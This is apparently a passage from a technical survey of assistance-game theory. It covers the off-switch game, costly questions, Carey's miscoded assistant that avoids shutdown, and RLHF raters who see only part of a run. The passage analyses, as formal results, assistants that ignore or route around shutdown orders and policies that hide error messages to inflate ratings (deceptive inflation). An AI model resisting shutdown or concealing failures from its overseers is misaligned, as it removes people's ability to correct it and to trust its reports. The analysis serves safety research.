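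For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with the slope π′. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if she overruled it at random.

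In numerical tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an assistant made more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more but is less useful. The expected reward is highest when the assistant's uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian belief. Extra uncertainty reduces usefulness more when the assistant has many actions to choose from, because it also has to pick the right one to propose.

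Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. The value of deferring is

p₊ r₊ e₊ + p₋ (1 − r₋) e₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that U is positive or negative, e₊ and e₋ are its average values in those cases, and r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities that the human then chooses correctly. Since p₋ is 1 − p₊, five numbers are enough to determine the assistant's best option.

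In the formula, the value of deferring depends on which kind of mistake the human tends to make. If an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6, deferring to an overcautious human who stops 70 per cent of good actions and every bad one is worth 0.6. Deferring to a credulous human who allows every good action and 70 per cent of bad ones is worth −0.1. Both humans choose wrongly 35 per cent of the time, but the assistant should defer only to the overcautious one.

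In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first signals her preference, and the assistant uses the signal to estimate U. If she is less than fully rational, the assistant will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about U, but uncertainty is not always enough, as the example with ε above 0.4 shows.

### Costly questions and repeated play

In the original game, asking takes no effort and the game ends after one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens when these conditions don't hold.

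If every question lowers the shared reward by c, the assistant should ask only when it expects asking to gain more than c. With an error-free human, asking about the action worth +4 or −6 gains 2 when the assistant thinks both values are equally likely, but only 0.3 when it is 95 per cent sure of +4. At c = 0.5, it should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be so annoying as to be practically useless.

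Long plans are harder to judge than single steps, so a human asked to approve whole plans will make more mistakes. This weakens the assistant's incentive to defer. Asking about one small step at a time makes each judgement easier, but the human has to answer more questions.

Another problem is that the optimal assistant may ignore a shutdown order when the game is repeated. In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the assistant can take an action worth −1 or another worth +1, without knowing either value at first. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The assistant learns that this action is bad but learns nothing about the other. Shutting down earns 0, while staying on and proposing the other action could earn 99 over the remaining rounds. The shutdown order is only a message in this version, and the optimal assistant ignores it.

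The problem arises because the human has only two replies. Freedman and Gleave add a third, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the assistant running. A rational human who expects a better proposal will choose "wait". An order to shut down therefore implies that no available action is worth taking, so the assistant has no reason to disobey it.

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, is that the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information about U. If the human makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, deferring in the original example is worth 1.5. If the assistant could learn U exactly by reading her messages, it would do better to bypass her and act only if U is +4, which is worth 2. An assistant that has learned everything it can about her reward may have no reason left to defer, an objection known as the problem of "fully updated deference".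 This does her no harm if what the assistant has learned is correct, but it may have become certain of something false.

### An assistant with the wrong reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an assistant can be uncertain about θ and still be impossible to correct. In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe option is worth 1, and a risky option is worth 2 − 52θ. A programming error gives one assistant in ten a reward function with the wrong sign, in which the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

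The faulty assistant has the right prior over θ, but it calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, which happens in 5 per cent of games, it takes the risky option and she loses 50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of games can add at most 1.45 to the expected reward, so the human would be better off without the assistant, whatever strategy she uses.

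Adding a shutdown command does not help. The faulty assistant treats the command as more evidence about θ, and shutting down earns 0, which is less than it expects from the risky option in either case.

Carey then programs the assistant to obey shutdown commands regardless of its calculations. The human can now ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the assistant heads for the risky one, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. But if the assistant can reach the risky option by a route where she cannot order a shutdown, the faulty assistant takes that route.

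Rewarding the assistant for shutting down creates new problems. If the reward is 100, even a working assistant shuts down, and the human gets nothing. If the reward instead equals what the assistant would expect to get by continuing, it has no reason to resist the command. But it will still avoid the switch if doing so gains it just 0.01, perhaps from reusing the switch's parts.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove that module. The earlier theorems remain valid, but they assume that the assistant's prior and reward function are correct. An off switch is most useful when one of them is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the study of such errors to future work.

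*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two other doubts. An assistant might not value learning, in which case the information in the human's decision gives it no reason to wait. Or it might value learning but not be certain that deferring will reveal her actual preferences.

### When the assistant knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption, but the human is still rational, her feedback still carries no penalty, and the two players still share the same reward. Each player receives a private observation, and then the assistant acts, defers or switches itself off, as before.

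In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job and can see whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these rewards:

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
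|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files. Not running the code gives a reward of 0.

If the assistant always defers, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. She has each version half the time, so the expected reward is 1.

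The optimal assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers to the human on modern code. Legacy code contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. On modern code, the human refuses version 1.0 and agrees to version 2.0, which contributes 5/4. The total is 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. An assistant that never deferred could earn only 1/2, so the human's judgement is valuable, but mainly when the code is modern.

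The human gives the same replies under both policies, but legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where she would have refused it for fear that it was modern. The assistant accepts a loss of 1 on version 2.0 to gain 3 on version 1.0. Even if she ignores what being asked implies about the code, she gives the same replies, and the assistant's best response is still to run legacy code without asking.

### When deferring is always optimal

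Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant's observations are *redundant*, meaning that they give no information about the state beyond what the human's observations already give. In the previous section's terms, the assistant's view is then a garbling of the human's. The human doesn't need to see the whole state or even know exactly what the assistant saw.

If the human sees everything the assistant sees, the assistant can always defer to her without losing reward. When both see exactly the same things, she can make any choice the assistant would have made, so letting her decide is optimal. Taking away some of the assistant's information cannot raise the best achievable reward, and it does not change the reward from always deferring, so deferring is still optimal. By the same argument, an assistant that sees everything the human sees never needs to defer.

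In the original off-switch game, the human knows U and the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't, so its observations are redundant. In the file-deletion game, she cannot see the code, so the assistant's observations include information she lacks.

Redundancy is sufficient but not necessary for the assistant to always defer. Garber and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the assistant need not defer more when the human learns more or when the assistant learns less.

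In the first, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B:

| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version number. The optimal assistant always defers, she approves the code only on version 2.0, and the expected reward is 1. If she can see the full number, she can approve type B code on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0, but she can do this reliably only if she knows that the code is type B. The optimal assistant therefore defers only for type B and runs type A without asking, so she can infer the type when it defers. The expected reward rises to 4/3, although the assistant defers half as often. If it still deferred every time, the expected reward would be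 7/6.

In the second counterexample, an assistant can fix bugs in a human's code. The human is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. She knows her own skill, and the assistant sees the number of bugs. Letting it fix few, some or many bugs gives a reward of 2, 3 or 4 respectively if she is a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 if she is an expert. The optimal assistant acts unasked when there are many bugs, since both novices and experts then benefit. Otherwise it defers to the human, and novices accept its help while experts decline. The expected reward is 11/6.

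Now suppose the assistant cannot distinguish "some" from "many". If it deferred in both cases, experts would have to accept or refuse without knowing which case they were in. The best policy is to act without asking whenever there are more than a few bugs, even though experts with only some bugs lose a little. The assistant now defers in a third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the expected reward falls to 5/3.

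In both examples, the players want the action taken in the best set of states they can achieve. Changing what either player can see changes which sets they can achieve, and the best of these may require the assistant to defer more or less often.

### Whether less deferring is a problem

Uncertainty about the reward can give an assistant a reason to accept correction, but uncertainty alone is not enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions from the earlier literature: the assistant's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the human must be rational enough for her decisions to be informative, and the assistant must have no other source of that information. The file-deletion game meets all three, yet the optimal assistant still acts without asking. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether the incentive remains when there are several assistants.

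A defender of assistance games can reply that the human should not want the assistant to defer more than this. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that always asked would lower the human's expected reward from 7/4 to 1. Freedman and Gleave also think that an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain may be more desirable than one that always asks. They add that the disobedient assistants in their examples usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human rejected.

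This is a good reply as long as the assistant's model is right. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 actually destroys important files, with a reward of −21, and the human knows this but the assistant's table still lists −1. An assistant that always asks earns 0, because she now refuses every time. The supposedly optimal assistant runs the legacy code without asking, for an expected reward of (3 − 21)/4 + 5/4 = −3.25. Deferring protects the human against errors in the assistant's model, but an assistant that trusts its model gives this protection no value when it calculates the best policy. Garber and colleagues make the related point that a payoff function may capture what a person acts to maximise without capturing everything she cares about.

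One alternative is to require the assistant to defer directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an assistant five objectives, including deferring, keeping the switch accessible and telling the truth, and ranks them so that its ordinary task cannot outweigh these three. Nayebi claims to prove that this makes the assistant corrigible in the single-round game with private observations, and extends the guarantee to longer interactions in which the assistant learns its objectives imperfectly.

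Garber and colleagues show that if an assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal way for the two to play in which the assistant always defers. In the file-deletion game, it only has to add whether the code is legacy or modern. The human can then block both bad combinations, and the expected reward is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, higher than the 7/4 from the assistant that sometimes acts without asking. If each question lowers her reward by c, the expected reward is 2 − c when the assistant always asks and 7/4 − c/2 when it asks only about modern code, so always asking is better for her as long as c is below 0.5.

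## Theory: ratings from people who see only part of what happened

The human in an off-switch game can stop an action before it does harm, but a person who rates an assistant's finished work can only report what she thinks of it, and she may have seen only part of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for training language models, relies on such reports. In a simple version, people compare pairs of outcomes, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score highly on that model.

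### RLHF as a restricted assistance game

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that RLHF can be seen as a special case of an assistance game in which the human's only action is to say which of two outcomes she prefers.

This restriction removes most of what she does in the full game, and *AssistanceZero* describes her as an outside source of feedback. She cannot make paperclips, run an experiment or switch the assistant off, so what she sees affects only her rating. In the logging example of Emmons and colleagues, by contrast, the log was valuable because she used it to decide what to do next.

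RLHF also separates learning from acting. Engineers usually fit the reward model before training the assistant against it, so the assistant gains nothing by learning more about the person it is helping. According to *AssistanceZero*, RLHF discourages clarifying questions. It also leaves no room for the human to teach the assistant, because the algorithm assumes her choices follow a fixed formula in which she is Boltzmann-rational and has seen both outcomes in full.

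If the formula is right, unlimited comparisons are enough to work out how much better each outcome is than every other, and therefore which policy is best. Lang and colleagues study what happens when the rater has seen only part of each outcome.

### How good the behaviour looks

Let x be everything that happens in one run of the assistant, and let G(x) be its true return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. The human sees only an observation O(x), such as a log file. Different runs can produce the same observation, so she forms a belief B(x | o), which is the probability she gives to run x after seeing o. To her, the observation is worth the average return under this belief:

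V(o) = Σ_x B(x | o) · G(x).

Given two observations o and o′, she prefers o with probability

σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The algorithm wrongly assumes that she saw both runs, so it looks for a return function Ĝ that makes σ(β[Ĝ(x) − Ĝ(x′)]) match her choices. Since σ never takes the same value twice, a perfect match requires

Ĝ(x) − Ĝ(x′) = V(O(x)) − V(O(x′)).

If we hold x′ fixed, Ĝ(x) equals V(O(x)) plus a constant. The algorithm has therefore learned G_obs(x) = V(O(x)), which is how good the run looks to the human. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the runs that policy π produces, when it should maximise J(π), the average of G.

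This derivation assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which does not train a separate reward model.

The gap between J_obs and J arises because the human's belief does not adjust as training changes the policy. If she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out and J_obs would equal J. She could even rate the policy without observing anything, by calculating its expected return. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

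### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G, or zero if it does not. Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors over the runs of policy π. Lang and colleagues then define two faults relative to a reference policy:

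- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The human overrates the policy more, and it looks better to her.
- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The human underrates the policy less, but it serves her worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but would be a worse use of the time. Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything.

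Suppose RLHF selects a policy π_obs that looks best but is not truly optimal, and compare it with a truly optimal policy π* that does not look best. The main theorem is that π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. For every run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, and averaging over runs gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, so the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must therefore be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻ or both. A higher Ē⁺ in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

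The theorem classifies RLHF's failures but does not establish how often they occur. Sometimes the policy that looks best to the human is the best, even though they misjudge its value.

### A hidden error message

In the first of Lang and colleagues' two main examples, an assistant has installed graphics drivers, which are worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA. A success adds 10 and a failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages, so the log shows successes but not failures. A hidden failure subtracts a further r because the human dislikes having errors hidden from her.

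A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. The assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If the human gives the hidden failure probability h, the log looks worth 1 − h(5 + r) to her. A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, RLHF favours hiding failures over showing them unless she is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The table shows the total return for two cases with r = 1:

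| After installing the drivers | True return (50% success) | How it looks (h = 0.5) | True return (10% success) | How it looks (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the installation works half the time, the assistant should attempt it and log any errors. RLHF instead selects the policy that discards the errors. The human rates this policy at 4.5 on average, 1.5 above its true value of 3. This is deceptive inflation, because the human overrates this policy but would have accurately rated the policy that logs errors.

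If the chance of success is below one in three, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But as long as success is possible at all, RLHF never selects stopping, however suspicious the human is. Trying and discarding any errors always looks better to her, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success looks much better. When she is very suspicious, as in the last column, silence in the log looks so bad that RLHF instead selects an attempt that leaves errors visible and will probably fail, which is overjustification.

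### A log that nobody wants to read

In the other example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A success adds 5 and a failure subtracts 1. The normal log records only failures, so if it does not mention NumPy, the installation may have succeeded or the assistant may not have tried it. A verbose option also records successes, but the human dislikes the long log, so a success with this option adds only 5 − r.

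Let t be the probability she gives to a quiet success when the log does not mention NumPy. With an even chance of success and r = 1, the assistant's options have these values beyond the value of installing Python:

| After installing Python | True value | How it looks (t = 0.9) | How it looks (t = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy with the normal log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
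| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

RLHF produces an assistant that does not attempt the installation if the human is trusting, and one that gives her long logs she does not want if she is distrustful. The switch between these outcomes happens at t = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, where p is the chance of success, which gives 0.3 here. RLHF does not select the normal log at any level of trust, because a quiet success looks the same as stopping and a failure looks worse. Lang and colleagues also simulated both examples, and the results were close to these predictions.

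By their definitions, stopping at t = 0.9 shows both faults. "Overjustification" is an odd name for stopping work and explaining nothing. The term applies here only because the human slightly underrates quiet successes, and an assistant that stops never has a quiet success.

The human cannot always fix the problem by choosing differently. Suppose there are three actions, where a is mediocre, b is harmful and c is best. The results of b and c look identical to the human, and c occasionally produces the result of a instead. Training then never favours c, whatever rule the human follows, because the algorithm must give the results of b and c the same reward. If that reward is higher than a's, b scores best because it produces the higher-reward result every time. If it is lower, a scores best.

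### What a known belief can recover

These failures happen partly because the algorithm assumes that the human saw everything. Suppose instead that it knows what she saw and knows her belief B exactly. Her choices then reveal V(o), up to a constant, for every observation o, and the algorithm must infer G from these averages.

It cannot tell two return functions apart if their difference, G′, averages to zero under her belief for every observation. Since a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, G′ must also be a sum of this kind. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the *ambiguity* and write it as

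ker B ∩ im Γ,

where ker B contains the functions that average to zero under her belief and im Γ contains the returns that some reward function can produce. They prove that her choices determine G up to a constant exactly when this set contains only zero.

In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the option that discards errors. Both kinds of success are worth 11 to the human. But if she considers them equally likely, she would make the same choices with values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors discarded, which also average 11. An algorithm that inferred 1 and 21 would train the assistant to discard errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

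In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. The algorithm can work out the value of stopping after Python from logs that have only one explanation. Comparing a run that stops immediately with one that fails immediately gives the effect of a failure. Subtracting this effect from the value of a run that installs Python and then fails gives the value of stopping after Python. When t = 0.9, the ambiguous log appears to be worth 4.5 more than stopping after Python, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

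Timing can also help identify the rewards. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Short and long gaps in the log then imply different mixtures of the two states, which gives the algorithm two equations for two unknown rewards.

Random noise in the observations can be easier to correct than missing information. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the human sees the right one two-thirds of the time. If she thinks both are equally likely beforehand, she values the two observations at 0 and 1. An algorithm that knows the error rate can multiply this difference by three to recover the true difference of 3.

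Knowing her belief can also make things worse if several reward functions still fit her choices. Suppose actions a and b look identical to her, she considers them equally likely, and each is worth 0, while c is worth 1. Ordinary RLHF would correctly choose c. An algorithm that models her belief could instead infer that a is worth 10 and b is worth −10, which fits her choices as well as the true values do, and choose a. It needs another rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

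In practice, nobody will know B exactly. The robustness theorem shows that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the returns is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · Q,

where ‖G‖ measures the size of the true returns and Q depends only on the human's true beliefs and the structure of the task. Q can be large when her beliefs barely distinguish some return functions from others.

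In the NumPy example, an error of 0.1 in t can be harmless or can change the policy. If t is really 0.9 but the algorithm assumes 0.8, it estimates the value of a quiet success at about 5.6 instead of 5 and still makes the right choice. If t is really 0.1 but the algorithm assumes 0.2, it estimates that value at only 2.5. A success with the verbose log is worth 4, so the algorithm chooses the verbose log.

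### Beliefs about features

A full model of B would need a probability for every possible history behind every observation, and people do not form such detailed beliefs. People can also misjudge what they see in full. For example, someone may read an entire mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore model beliefs about features, which are the general properties of a run that matter to the human. Let λ_f(x) be the degree to which run x really has feature f, ε_f(o) the degree to which she believes it does after seeing o, and r_f the value she places on that feature. Then

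G(x) = Σ_f λ_f(x) · r_f, and V(o) = Σ_f ε_f(o) · r_f.

An algorithm with access to ε can interpret her feedback as a judgment of what she believed had happened. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the algorithm has access to what the evaluators believed, it can treat their approval as evidence that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

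Ambiguity can remain here too. Suppose a human values correctness in a proof at 8 and clarity at 2, but thinks that every clear proof is correct and every unclear one is wrong. An AI could learn from her ratings only that the two features together are worth 10. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains. One sufficient condition is that her beliefs across all observations vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

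Designers do not know which features the evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré also consider substitute models. A substitute *covers* the true model if it can represent every return function the true model allows, together with the resulting feedback. If a covering model is complete, the algorithm can use it in place of the true one. Coverage holds when a linear map can translate the substitute's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, because researchers can already use linear maps to extract human-interpretable features from language models' internal representations. The proposal is preliminary, and it depends on the foundation model representing the evaluator's false beliefs as well as the truth.

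### Why a shared reward can favour showing errors

In the full assistance game, the assistant receives the true return whatever the human believes. In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, the expected return is 3.5 for logging errors and 3 for discarding them, so the assistant would log them.

In an optimal policy pair, the human also knows the assistant's policy. If she knew that it always tried to install CUDA and discarded errors, she could infer from a log that mentioned only the drivers that CUDA had failed to install. She would then value the policy at 3, its true value. In RLHF she values it at 4.5 because she still thinks the assistant may have stopped without trying to install CUDA.

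An assistant that shares the human's reward can still fail if it misunderstands her feedback. If it wrongly assumed she had seen everything, it would draw the same false conclusions from her ratings as RLHF does, and it could discard errors because it had inferred that she wanted them discarded. It needs a good model of what she saw and believed, and even then several reward functions may fit her ratings.

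The full game offers more ways to deal with this uncertainty. The assistant can keep a belief over all the reward functions that fit and choose the policy that does best on average. The human can test whether CUDA works as well as compare logs. Lang and colleagues suggest bringing RLHF closer to this by giving evaluators a full view of some runs, although this is expensive, or by letting them question the assistant about what they cannot see. Questions help only if the answers are truthful, and their theorems do not cover false answers because they assume that the human's observations depend only on the state of the world. An assistant that manages someone's investments could break this assumption by reporting gains that do not exist.

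## Theory: people who make mistakes when they act

A person who sees everything and knows exactly what she wants can still mislead an assistant by choosing the wrong action. In the 2016 game, the assistant assumes she acts optimally, so it rules out every θ for which her action would be a mistake, including the true θ if she errs. To recover from such an error, the assistant needs a model of how people make mistakes, which also determines how much it can learn from each of her actions.

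### Boltzmann-rational choice

The usual model makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones. A *Boltzmann-rational* person with reward parameter θ chooses action a with probability

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a; θ)) / Σ_{a′} exp(β · Q(a′; θ)),

where Q(a; θ) is the total reward she expects after taking a. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect play. If one option is worth g more than another, she is exp(βg) times as likely to choose it.

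In the office-supplies game, a person with θ = 0.9 who considers only the two items she makes herself values two staples at 0.2, one of each at 1, and two paperclips at 1.8. At β = 1 she chooses these with probabilities of 12, 27 and 61 per cent. At β = 5 she makes two paperclips 98 per cent of the time.

The assistant multiplies its belief in each θ by P(a | θ) and rescales. Every action has a positive probability under every θ, so later actions can correct an early mistake. With a uniform prior and β = 1, seeing the person make two staples lowers the mean of θ from 0.5 to about 0.35, compared with 0.25 if the person never made mistakes. Ninety staples are then worth about 58, so the assistant should still make them.

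β is hard to interpret without knowing which consequences the person considers. At β = 0.1, if she counts only the items she makes herself, she is 1.17 times as likely to make two paperclips as two staples. If she also counts the assistant's response, the total reward is 82.8 after two paperclips and 9.2 after two staples, so she is about 1,570 times as likely to make the paperclips at the same β.

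It can help an assistant to assume that the human makes some errors, even when she is deliberately teaching it. In their grid-navigation test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the assistant assumed she was, and its loss was smallest at an intermediate level. An assistant that models her behaviour as random learns nothing from a demonstration. If it models her as perfect, many different values of θ predict the same path, so she can't show it which one is hers.

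### A wrong item with probability ε

A simpler model gives every mistake the same probability. Suppose the human gives an expert demonstration but, whatever her θ, makes two of the wrong item with probability ε. The assistant knows ε and sees two staples.

With probability 1 − ε she meant it, so θ is below 1/2 and has a mean of 1/4. With probability ε she slipped, so θ is above 1/2 and has a mean of 3/4. The overall mean is

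m = (1 − ε) · 1/4 + ε · 3/4 = 1/4 + ε/2.

Only the mean matters in the last round, so the assistant compares

- 90 staples, worth 90(1 − m) = 90(3/4 − ε/2) = 67.5 − 45ε, with
- 50 of each, worth 50.

Making only staples is best while 67.5 − 45ε > 50, or ε < 17.5/45 = 7/18 (about 0.39). By symmetry, the same limit applies after two paperclips. Beyond it, the assistant should make the mixed batch. (If ε is above 11/18, she is wrong so reliably that the assistant should make the opposite of what she made.)

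The human's own items are worth 1.5 − ε on average, so the expected total is 69 − 46ε for ε up to the limit. In that range, an assistant that wrongly treated her as an error-free expert would make the same choices and lose nothing. At ε = 1/2, it would lose 5 compared with hedging.

The limit is 7/18, or about 0.39. This is half the 7/9 that applied when θ could be redrawn at random between rounds, because a redrawn θ stays on the same side of 1/2 half the time. But slips are easier to overcome than drift if they are independent. At ε = 0.4, one demonstration is too weak to act on. If two demonstrations agree, the chance that both are wrong falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, so the assistant should specialise.

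A constant ε is also harsher than Boltzmann error, because it makes a person with θ = 0.9 as likely to slip as one with θ = 0.51, although her slip loses far more reward. Boltzmann slips come mostly from people with θ near 0.5, who value the two items almost equally. In the Boltzmann version where the person considers only her own items, specialising remains best down to a β of about 0.34. At that β, even someone who cares only about staples makes two of them just 45 per cent of the time.

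### Planning around a fallible human

An assistant that plans several steps ahead has to predict the human's mistakes as well as interpret them. Malik and colleagues' method for speeding up CIRL also makes this possible. It relies on the human knowing both θ and the state of the world.

Planning starts at the last step and works backwards. A plan σ for the assistant consists of an action a_R now and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each action a_H that the human might take. For each plan, the planner stores its value α_σ(s) in every hidden state s, which combines the state of the world with θ. Once the follow-up plans have values, each human action has one too:

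Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_{s′} T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_{v(a_H)}(s′).

Here T is the probability of reaching s′, with θ unchanged. A rational human takes the action with the highest value, so the plan is worth

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max_{a_H} Q_H(s, a_H, σ).

This is the modified Bellman update. A Bellman update computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. When the assistant's plan is fixed, the human's action for one recipe has no effect on the reward under another, so the best decision rule takes the best action for each recipe separately. With three actions and six recipes, finding it requires six comparisons of three actions, whereas the original reduction searched all 3⁶ = 729 decision rules for the human.

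Malik and colleagues prove that their shortcut preserves the optimal solution. In a version of their cooking game with three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the shortcut took five seconds. It would fail if the assistant had private observations, because the human could no longer tell which follow-up plan her action would trigger.

To allow for mistakes, the planner replaces the maximum with an average over what she might do:

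α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H, σ).

π_H can be the Boltzmann formula or any other rule that gives her choice probabilities as a function of the action values. The planning cost stays the same. Plan values now include the human's future errors, so the assistant can favour plans that leave less room for expensive ones.

The designer still has to supply π_H, including the value of β. The rule also has to use the correct action values. It doesn't describe a person who misjudges what the assistant will do next, because she chooses according to wrong values.

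### When a summary is better than the full page

Planning around a human's mistakes can lead an assistant to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which a human has to run a command with one of two flags (options that change what the command does). One flag is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her either the full manual page, which gives both values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. Neither player has private information. The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and understands whatever she reads.

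With the full page, she faces a gap of 7 half the time and a gap of 1 otherwise. Her expected reward is

½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86.

With the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average, so she always faces a gap of 4 and gets

4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

A perfect chooser would get 4 either way. She loses more with the full page because it shows her when the choice hardly matters, and she then errs 27 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when the gap is 7. With the summary she errs 1.8 per cent of the time in both cases, which is more often than with the full page when the choice is important and much less often when it is trivial. At these numbers the second effect is larger.

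The earlier theorem showed that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere if the human acts optimally, because she can read the full page and then choose as if she had read only the summary. A Boltzmann-rational human cannot choose to disregard the details, so this reasoning does not apply to her.

The result depends on error rates falling as the stakes rise. If she errs with a constant probability ε, both pages are worth 4(1 − ε) and the assistant has no reason to prefer either. More generally, let e(g) be her error rate when the gap is g, so that she loses g · e(g) on average. The summary is better when

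4 · e(4) < ½ · [1 · e(1) + 7 · e(7)].

Other error models can satisfy this inequality, so the Boltzmann formula itself is not essential. Nor does it always favour the summary:

| β | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.41 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The switch comes at β of about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra detail does not hurt when β is small enough, but does hurt when β is large and the detail shows only how much better the best option is. (The second result is printed with the inequality reversed, but the proof gives this direction.) The assistant should therefore show the more erratic chooser the full page. For any β, there is some game in which the assistant should withhold detail, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on her choices as multiplying β by ten.

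The gain in this example is at most about 0.09, or 2 per cent of the reward. The model also treats carelessness over small stakes as pure loss, although a person may sensibly be saving her attention for something else. Emmons and colleagues suggest a more familiar reason to prefer the summary, that people are more likely to misread a long page, but their calculation leaves this out. If she erred 5 per cent of the time after reading the long page and 2 per cent after the summary, whatever the stakes, the gain from the summary would be 0.12.

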